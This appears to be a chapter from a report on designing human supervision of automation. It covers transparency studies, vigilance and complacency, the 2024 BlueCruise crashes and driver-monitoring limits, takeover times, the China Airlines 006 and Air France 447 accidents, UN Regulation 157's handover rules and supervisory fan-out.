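Another approach is to show the supervisor how the automation works as it runs, which human factors researchers call transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on transparency with licensed crews in full nuclear plant simulators. The same two researchers also tested nuclear crews with a stuck relief valve.

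The first two experiments studied automation of individual plant components, such as controllers, interlocks and protections. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and some versions also gave spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, crews with these displays responded faster to upsets, noticed more process deviations and found the work less demanding. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

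In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures to start up a cold plant. Extra displays showed the step in progress, past and planned actions, and any alerts. This time transparency brought no clear benefit. Situation awareness, workload and success in reaching the goals were about the same with or without the extra displays, but crews who had them noticed fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information.

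One explanation is that the crews watched the automation instead of the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment, apparently this one, as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, since the crews did not report a higher workload. But the third experiment also differed from the others in where the information appeared. The component displays added it to what operators were already looking at, while the procedure displays were separate screens. So the experiments can't show whether the type of automation or the layout made the difference.

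### What explanations can and cannot fix

Transparency seems to help across many experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally positive trend, usually without extra workload, though 12 used non-expert participants. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation.

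Depending more on automation is fine when it is right, but some people become too willing to agree with it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites a study in which this bias made people's decisions less accurate. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study of software for avoiding collisions at sea. Showing the software's reasoning improved navigators' awareness, especially of what would happen next, but showing too much sometimes led them to make decisions passively.

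An explanation also repeats the mistakes of the system it explains. If the Royal Majesty's autopilot had displayed its reasoning as "Position is 100 metres right of the track, so steering slightly left," the officers would have seen an accurate account of the calculation and become more confident that they were in the shipping lane. To find the error, they needed information from outside the calculation, such as the water depth or the second receiver's position. An AI agent's activity log has the same weakness if the agent's own reports are the only evidence that a step succeeded.

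The most useful explanations therefore show what the machine's conclusion depends on and how to check it. A remote agent supervising the robotaxi in Austin would learn little from "no active signals detected", but would know to wait for a better view after reading "stop arm hidden by a passing van for two seconds". Designers should test explanations with cases in which the machine is wrong, and count how often people reject its advice. If they test only cases in which it is right, an explanation that makes people agree with everything will get a perfect score.

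## Keeping the supervisor attentive

A good display helps only a supervisor who is paying attention. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that almost always works, so car makers now use cameras and other sensors to check that drivers are paying attention. These sensors can be wrong, as two fatal crashes in 2024 showed.

### Why people stop watching

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its radar operators could search for submarines before starting to miss them. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of the task and described the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Observers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the observers had to press a key.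 They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second and slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Some of the decline may be a real loss of perception, and some may be a change in what people are willing to report. Someone who has learnt that the pointer rarely makes a double jump may want stronger evidence before pressing the key. Mackworth prevented the decline by alternating half-hours of watching and rest, or by telling observers how they were doing. Drivers rarely get such feedback, because looking away from an empty road usually has no consequences.

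Mackworth's observers had only one task, but most supervisors have several. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 nonpilots steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed.

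Of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, the automation always caught 14 (87.5%) for one group and 9 (56%) for another. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Over four half-hour sessions, people with constant automation detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with varying automation detected about 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. The two constant groups did about equally badly, so people can become complacent even about a mediocre machine if its performance is constant.

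In a second experiment, 16 people only had to monitor the gauges, and they detected failures well however reliable the machine was. This suggests that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone watched too little, since a busy person ought to check a fairly reliable machine less often. His point matters more for deciding whether to blame the operator than for design, since a designer has to deal with the missed failures either way.

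### Trust and reliability

How closely people watch a machine also depends on how much they trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, and too little leads people to switch off automation that would have helped them.

Personal experience is a poor way to calibrate trust when failures are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a car fails to react to a stationary vehicle once in 50,000 miles. After 12,000 miles, 79% of drivers will not have seen it happen. They have good evidence that the car usually works, but almost none about what happens when it doesn't.

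Reliability also varies with the situation. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes an example in BlueCruise, a Level 2 system from Ford that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to watch the road. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has only detected as stationary, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this limit, and a driver who has often seen the car stop behind a queue at 40 mph could easily expect it to do the same at 75.

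The NTSB also cites a survey of people who owned Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12% and 52% of owners were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving, although none of the systems was.

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was doing about 75 mph, and neither BlueCruise nor the driver braked. The road was straight and lit, the Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

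The Ford's driver had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gives an alert. If the driver still doesn't look back, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes. But looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

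The driver got alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The camera's recording of the last five seconds can be used to compare Ford's timer with a running total of the time he spent looking away over the previous 30 seconds. The total is a minimum because it assumes that he watched the road whenever there is no record. It does count five seconds of looking away before each alert, since the alert would not have sounded otherwise.

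| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Ford's timer afterwards | Total time looking away, past 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen, 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s | 11.0 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 10.6 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen, 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 10.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 10.2 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen, 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 10.2 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 10.0 s |

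The driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds. Ford's software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, treats ten seconds of looking away within 30 as distraction. By that measure the driver was distracted from the second alert until the crash. A warning based on the total could have continued when Ford's stopped, with the car still about 270 metres from the Honda. (The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this includes time before the 30 seconds began.)

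A real system also has to clear the total, or it would keep warning drivers after they started paying attention again. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP clears it after a two-second look at the road. Nobody knows where the driver was looking between eight and five seconds before impact. If he watched the road for two of those three seconds, the total would have restarted from zero and reached at most five seconds by the crash, so he would have received no further warning. Adding up glances describes his behaviour much better than Ford's timer did, but it might not have saved the Honda's driver.

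His glances at the road were too short to help much. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people briefly saw clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. Drivers come across a stopped car on an open motorway at night even less often than that.

### The Philadelphia crash

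Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota. The Toyota had apparently broken down, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

In this case, the camera recorded the driver looking ahead throughout the last five seconds, and the software rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

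Investigators sat a driver of similar height in another Mach-E and had him hold a phone in the same place. The software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. It correctly recognised when he looked at the dashboard just below the windscreen. The camera could track roughly where his eyes were pointing, but it couldn't detect the phone blocking his view.

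The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal standard of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. (In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda was at about four times the Texas standard, which may be why he had stopped there.)

The Ford was doing 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. At that speed, the driver had about five seconds to see the stopped cars around the bend, if nothing blocked her view. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight, and the automatic emergency brakes would have had a better chance of working. The Ford's radar and camera detected the Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, when automatic braking required 5.

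BlueCruise could run without the feature that keeps the car near the speed limit. Even with it on, drivers could set the car to go 20 mph over the limit, so the car could still have been travelling at 65 mph where the limit was 45.

The NTSB names over-reliance on automation as a factor in both crashes. The evidence for this is strong in San Antonio, where the driver knew the system and had ignored the road for long stretches. In Philadelphia, over-reliance is harder to separate from the effect of alcohol, because drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without automation, and investigators could not interview the driver or examine her phone. Whatever caused the crash, the driver monitor failed, because it classified a drunk driver with a phone in front of her face as attentive.

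### Missing crash data and the recommendations

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, a month after it happened. Ford's cars sent the company data about BlueCruise, but did not report whether the airbags had gone off.

US manufacturers have had to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems since July 2021. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars transmitted. A company whose cars don't transmit this data will report fewer crashes, so the figures can't be used to compare safety.

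The records inside the cars were incomplete too. In San Antonio, the module meant to store what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. In Philadelphia, the module kept only the last two seconds, so investigators couldn't tell when a car in front had swerved aside and revealed the stopped vehicles. Without Ford's help, they could not even have confirmed that BlueCruise was on. US rules for crash recorders do not cover driving automation.

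The NTSB issued six new recommendations. It has no power to enforce them.

- Ford should make its monitor add up short looks away, distinguish the road from objects in front of it, and give alerts soon enough to keep looks away short.
- Ford should keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.
- NHTSA should require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars.
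- NHTSA should require these cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- NHTSA should require them to record what the automation was doing and which alerts it gave.
- The US Department of Transportation should publish guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds.

The NTSB also repeated an older call for cars that detect drunk drivers. Congress had required a rule on this by November 2024, and NHTSA missed the deadline.

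### How drivers adapt to the monitor

Better sensors may not be enough, because drivers learn what a sensor responds to. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies, both published in full in 2025, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, and researchers at MIT. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only with a steering-wheel force sensor.

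The drivers set off 3,858 warnings in over 19,300 km, or one every 5 km, according to the Malay Mail (2024). They usually responded in about three seconds by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. A nudge is enough for the sensor whether or not the driver looks up. Before a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the NTSB found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

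The other study followed three groups of people driving Volvos for four weeks. According to IIHS, drivers in all three groups were more distracted with partial automation.

Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common such habits are, and a camera is harder to get around than a steering-wheel sensor. But the Philadelphia driver may have managed it. She got an alert 26 seconds before the crash and none after that, and the NTSB thinks she probably chose where to hold her phone to avoid alerts.

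### Monitoring the driver's gaze

Euro NCAP's criteria are stricter than those Ford's 2022 system met. They are not law, but car makers need the points awarded for meeting them to get good ratings. The comparison below draws on Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) and *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), both updated in July.

| Behaviour | Ford, 2022 | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
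|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Any look at the road resets the timer | Warning after 10 seconds in 30, or another method the manufacturer proposes |
| Look at the road that clears the count | 0.2 seconds | Manufacturer decides |
| Phone held in front of the windscreen | Counts as watching the road | Warning if it is to the left or right, but the central area is exempt |

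The last two rows are weak points. If a manufacturer let half a second clear the count, its system would have caught the San Antonio driver's last few glances, which were all shorter, but a driver who looked up for slightly longer each time could read a screen indefinitely. The exemption for the central area seems to cover the place where the Philadelphia driver held her phone, so a car could earn full points and still make the same mistake.

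Even perfect eye tracking would not measure attention, and gaze monitoring can make people look without making them ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise very reliable automation on a test track for about half an hour. The car in front then pulled aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object. Many apparently expected their car to deal with it.

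One way to avoid this problem is to use the gaze data to adjust the car's assistance systems. Euro NCAP gives its highest ratings only to cars that adjust the sensitivity of these systems to the driver's state. Such a car can give a collision warning earlier when the driver is looking at the screen, without repeatedly alerting the driver on an empty road. This works only if the car detects the hazard in time, which neither Ford did.

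### Alerts and lockouts

Alerts have to come early to be useful. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes one Nissan system that gave audible and visual alerts after about six seconds and pulsed the brakes after about 21. Seven other systems didn't combine two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers 470 metres in 15 seconds.

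Drivers who get too many alerts become annoyed or learn to dismiss them. Still, IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* suggests that car makers may have little trouble persuading people to accept monitoring. Subaru's system also works when the driver is not using automation, which is most of the time.

A lockout goes further by disabling the automation for a while after repeated inattention. Unlike a nudge of the wheel, this penalizes the driver. In an IIHS survey reported by CBT News, about 40% of people who used Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said they had been locked out. The figure shows that many drivers reach the limit, but not whether they behave better afterwards. A lockout also depends on the monitor detecting inattention, and neither Ford driver would have triggered one in the last five seconds.

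### Giving the supervisor something to do

Under shared control, drivers can adjust the steering slightly without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people used to such systems were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. Autobody News reports that, in the underlying survey of 1,260 owners, those used to shared control were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel.

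These are answers to an online survey, and the systems came from different brands, whose customers may differ in other ways. BlueCruise already allowed shared steering, but neither Ford driver was using it. Shared control probably helps more when drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel anyway.

The same idea applies outside cars. In a later experiment with the engine gauges, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes partway through. Afterwards, they were better at noticing when the automation failed. A warehouse could have its supervisor route robots by hand for part of each shift, though this would slow the work somewhat. Planting test errors also gives supervisors something to find.

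### Removing the need to watch

The surest remedy for inattention is a machine that does not need watching. A Level 4 car does not need watching within its set conditions, but a manufacturer can't turn a Level 2 car into a Level 4 car by adding a better camera.

It can, however, automate the response to the most dangerous failures. From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to brake automatically for stationary vehicles, day and night. The cars will have to avoid a collision at up to 62 mph, and at least start braking at up to 90. The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car had braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of about 75. In a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39.

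A manufacturer could also leave out automated steering and keep the automatic braking. This would probably reduce safety very little. IIHS studied BMW and Nissan cars from 2013 to 2019 and found that partial automation added no safety benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features. The president of IIHS compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. Newer systems may do better, but their manufacturers have not yet shown that the benefits make up for the loss of driver attention.

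## Handing control from machine to person

Even an attentive supervisor has to switch from watching to controlling, sometimes within seconds. A takeover has six steps: the person notices that something needs attention, looks in the right place, understands the situation, decides what to do, acts, and then steadies the machine. These steps can overlap or happen out of order. For example, a driver may grab the wheel at the sound of a warning before understanding the situation.

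### How long drivers take

Most of the measurements come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments. Takeover time ran from the car's takeover request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 85 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

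The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They could probably have reacted sooner but had no reason to, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. Some experiments compared two conditions directly, with these average differences:

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
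| Eyes closed instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of only a visual one* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

The effect of practice suggests that the overall mean takeover time underestimates how long drivers take on the road. Participants soon learn that the experiment is about takeovers, while a driver on the motorway may go months without one. Nearly all the experiments were also run in simulators, with only five in real cars.

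Designers have to plan for slow drivers as well as average ones. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that average takeover times don't show that some people took much longer, and that collisions are outliers. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 then takes more than 8 seconds, and one in about 370 more than 10.

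### Hands return before understanding does

A driver who has just touched the brake or wheel may not yet know what is going on. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues tested this in a simulator (*Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*, 2018). About 90% of heavily distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel within six or seven seconds and had switched off the automation within seven or eight. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for as many to glance at the mirror and the speedometer.

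Understanding also comes in parts. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who has to change lanes to avoid an obstacle needs to know those speeds. (The participants only watched a screen, so these times are a rough guide to what happens in a car.)

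What drivers do before a handover affects how aware they are of their surroundings. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, found that automation can improve situation awareness compared with manual driving when drivers are trying to spot things around them, but reduces it when they do other tasks. Highly automated driving gives them more opportunity to do so. In the studies reviewed, people using it completed about two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen as people driving manually.

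The last step, regaining stable control, can take the longest. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that when the automation switched off in response to drivers looking away, they needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. Weaver and DeLucia's (2022) meta-analysis of takeover speed and quality found that people generally did better with more time.

If a designer allows 2.72 seconds for a takeover, control will often pass to a driver who is holding the wheel but doesn't know what is in the next lane.

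### Bumpless transfer

Process engineers have a good solution to one part of the problem. Suppose an operator has been heating a tank by hand, with the steam valve 70% open, and now switches to automatic control. A common type of controller calculates the valve opening u from two terms:

u = Ke + I

Here e is the error, or how many degrees too cold the tank is, and K is the strength of the response to it. I is the integral term, which builds up from past errors and provides the steady opening the tank needs.

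If K is 2% per degree and the tank is 5 degrees too cold, the first term is 10%. If I still has an old value of 30%, the controller makes the valve jump from 70% to 40%, although the tank is already too cold.

Bumpless transfer prevents this jolt by matching the incoming controller's output to the current output. Just before the switch, the software sets I to 70 − 10 = 60%. The valve stays at 70%, and the controller adjusts it gradually from there.

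The same method works in the other direction. While the controller is in charge, the manual setting follows the automatic one, so an operator who takes over starts with the valve where the controller left it.

This keeps the valve from jumping at the handover, but the handover may still be difficult for the operator. Suppose the tank normally needs 40% steam and now needs 60% because some of its insulation has come off. The controller's integral term reflects the change, but the operator is given only the valve position. A display should show how much correction the controller is applying and how much is normal. It should also announce the switch, because a smooth one is easy to miss.

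### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost thrust. The two left engines now produced more thrust than the remaining right engine, which turned the nose to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the left rudder pedal, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It used the roll controls to keep the wings level instead, and had to apply more and more correction as the aircraft slowed.

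The captain was concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed, and did not apply the rudder. The autopilot had turned the control wheel well to the left to compensate, which kept the aircraft roughly level and made the problem easy to overlook. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, he also removed its correction. The aircraft rolled to the right in cloud and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. The forces on the aircraft reached 5.1 times gravity, and two people suffered serious injuries.

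The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments (reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985*). It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Code7700's case study, written by a pilot, questions whether this fully explains why two experienced pilots missed so much, and suggests that jet lag played a larger part.

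In process-control terms, the autopilot had a large integral term and the captain started with none. Moving his controls to match the autopilot's would have prevented the jolt but still left him with an imbalance he had not noticed. An alert when the autopilot had used, say, half of its available correction would have given him time to apply the rudder first.

Cruise is a bad time to rely on pilots to notice such things unaided. After other 747 upsets, the NTSB (1992) warned that crews on long flights might relax their vigilance and miss a slow roll until it was too late. Those cases involved suspected faults in the autopilot itself, but the pilots faced a similar monitoring problem.

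### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying almost normally at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the airspeed probes, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), and the autopilot disconnected, so the co-pilots had to take over.

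The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders:

| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again, but the aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
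| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying keeps making nose-up inputs |
| 97 s | The captain returns. Within seconds, the stall warning stops |
| About 130 s | The pilot flying makes nose-down inputs, and the stall warning soon starts again |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning depended on measurements of that angle, which the software treated as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. So the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning returned.

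This feedback was badly misleading, but it can't have caused the stall, which began earlier. It is unclear how much the feedback affected the pilot, since he had kept raising the nose through most of the previous 54 seconds of continuous warning. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. When a warning can't work, the display should show that it is unavailable, so that pilots don't assume the danger has passed because the warning is silent.

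The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the BEA attributed the pilot's excessive first inputs to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection. The BEA also found that a lack of training in handling the aircraft at high altitude made the problem worse, according to FlightGlobal. Startle plausibly explains the first few seconds, but it explains less about the next four minutes, in which the crew never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

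The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but did not display a clear message about it. The co-pilots had to infer it from the speed displays and a list of other messages, which one of them read out in a disorganised way. The crew did not use the drill for unreliable airspeed, which was based on holding a suitable pitch and engine power. A message such as "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and power" would have given them the reason for the takeover and a first action.

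The crew's mistakes also don't fully explain the crash. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that their training met regulatory standards and that the European regulator had studied probe icing and decided not to require a change. The BEA recommended better training and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds, according to *Flying*.

### Two crews who coped

Two other emergencies from the same period ended much better. On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, shortly after take-off from Singapore, damaging many of the aircraft's systems. On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 soon after it left New York, and the captain landed on the Hudson River.

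| | Air France 447 | Qantas 32 | US Airways 1549 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from problem to end of flight | 4 min 23 s | About 1¾ hours | About 3½ min |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Two, then three | Five | Two |
| First sign of the problem | Autopilot disconnected, speed readings fell | Loud bangs, then a flood of alerts | Crew saw the birds and felt the engines lose thrust |
| Outcome | All 228 died | All 469 unhurt | All 155 survived |

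Although the damage was severe, the Qantas crew had enough time and people to take over parts of the job gradually. The autopilot still worked, so they could hold a steady course while they spent about 50 minutes on the initial checklists. With three extra pilots on board, they could divide the work and check one another. They tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach.

The US Airways crew had less time than the Air France crew, so time can't be the whole explanation. They knew almost immediately what had happened, and their instruments still gave them reliable speeds. The captain said "my aircraft" as he took the controls, and the first officer confirmed it and went on with the engine checklist. On the Air France flight, one co-pilot took control and the other took it back almost at once, both without announcing it.

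These differences suggest what a designer might provide, but three flights are too few to establish which difference mattered most, and the faults, weather and phase of flight also varied. Readers of the Air France timeline already know that the aircraft was stalling, while the pilots had to work it out at night from contradictory indications.

Other crews who had the same fault are a fairer comparison. The BEA examined 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings on Airbus A330s and A340s, none of which ended in a crash. So the handover was usually survivable, even with the existing displays and training. It may still have been badly designed, because a system that depends on an unprepared crew can work 13 times and then fail.

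### A worked timetable from UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) specifies how a car should hand control to its driver. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. While the car drives itself, the driver can do something else but has to be available to take over.

| Time | Requirement |
|---|---|
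| Before any request | The car checks that the driver is in the seat, belted and available |
| 0 s | The car gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. It stops films and other entertainment on its own screens |
| By 4 s | The warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel |
| Up to 10 s | The car keeps driving. It may slow down but does not normally stop |
| From 10 s | If the driver has not taken over, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |

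A severe failure is an exception, and the car may start stopping immediately.

If an event is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car has to issue the request early enough to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The request therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit, more than 19 seconds before the car would stop. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

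Sudden obstacles, however, leave little time for a takeover. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect them at least 150 metres ahead, which is only about four seconds away at that speed. Asking a driver who is watching a film to take over would be nearly useless, so the regulation makes the car responsible for emergency braking or swerving. Takeovers are suitable only for problems that can wait, because people take time to respond, which is also why engineers install automatic protection.

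Ten seconds' warning is reasonable for getting a driver's hands back on the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten adequate. But Vogelpohl's drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer. When the map shows a road closure several kilometres away, the car should give much more warning than the minimum.

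### Designing the handover

Control should also pass in stages. If the driver responds by taking the wheel, the regulation requires the car to check that the driver is looking mainly at the road or mirrors before it gives up control. The check is sensible, but the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment who crashed while looking at the road would have passed it.

After the driver takes over, the car may keep helping with the steering while gradually reducing that help, and its emergency braking stays on. To help prevent mode confusion, the car must not automatically switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed.

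According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in October 2026 that the car should reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and be able to increase it again if the driver isn't managing safely. They also want evidence that the driver has responded appropriately to the transition, which would test more than the driver's gaze. However, a car that takes control back has to make very clear who is driving.

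The proposals would amend a broader regulation on automated driving. A UN forum approved that regulation in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

The car should also tell the driver why it is requesting a takeover. Regulation 157 requires it to record whether the reason was a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or something else. It has to tell the driver about failures, but any other explanatory text is optional. With a message such as "Take over: lane markings missing", the driver would know what to look at first. The message should be short and follow a sound or vibration, because drivers looking at a phone won't see the message.

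Finally, the machine needs a safe state to enter if nobody responds. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach, but a car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane, where on a fast motorway it becomes the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Stopping on the hard shoulder is much better. Where there is no shoulder, the manufacturer may need to lower the system's maximum speed or keep it off that road.

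An airliner can't stop and wait for its pilots, but its automation can often do more than switch itself off. If an autopilot lost its airspeed readings, it could keep the wings level, briefly hold the last steady pitch and engine power, and announce why it is doing so while the crew work out what has happened. Engineers would have to make sure this mode doesn't use the faulty readings and shows any correction it is holding. Otherwise it could hide a growing problem, as the autopilot did on China Airlines flight 006.

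## Setting how many machines one person supervises

A handover works only if the supervisor is free to accept it. A driver supervises one car, but a warehouse supervisor or remote agent may be busy with another machine when a handover request arrives. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise at once.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, work out fan-out from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then takes to get it going again. Each machine uses a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, so the number of machines that fit is:

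FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. Its fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. A machine that someone has to steer continuously has a neglect time near zero, so its fan-out is about 1 no matter how skilled the operator is.

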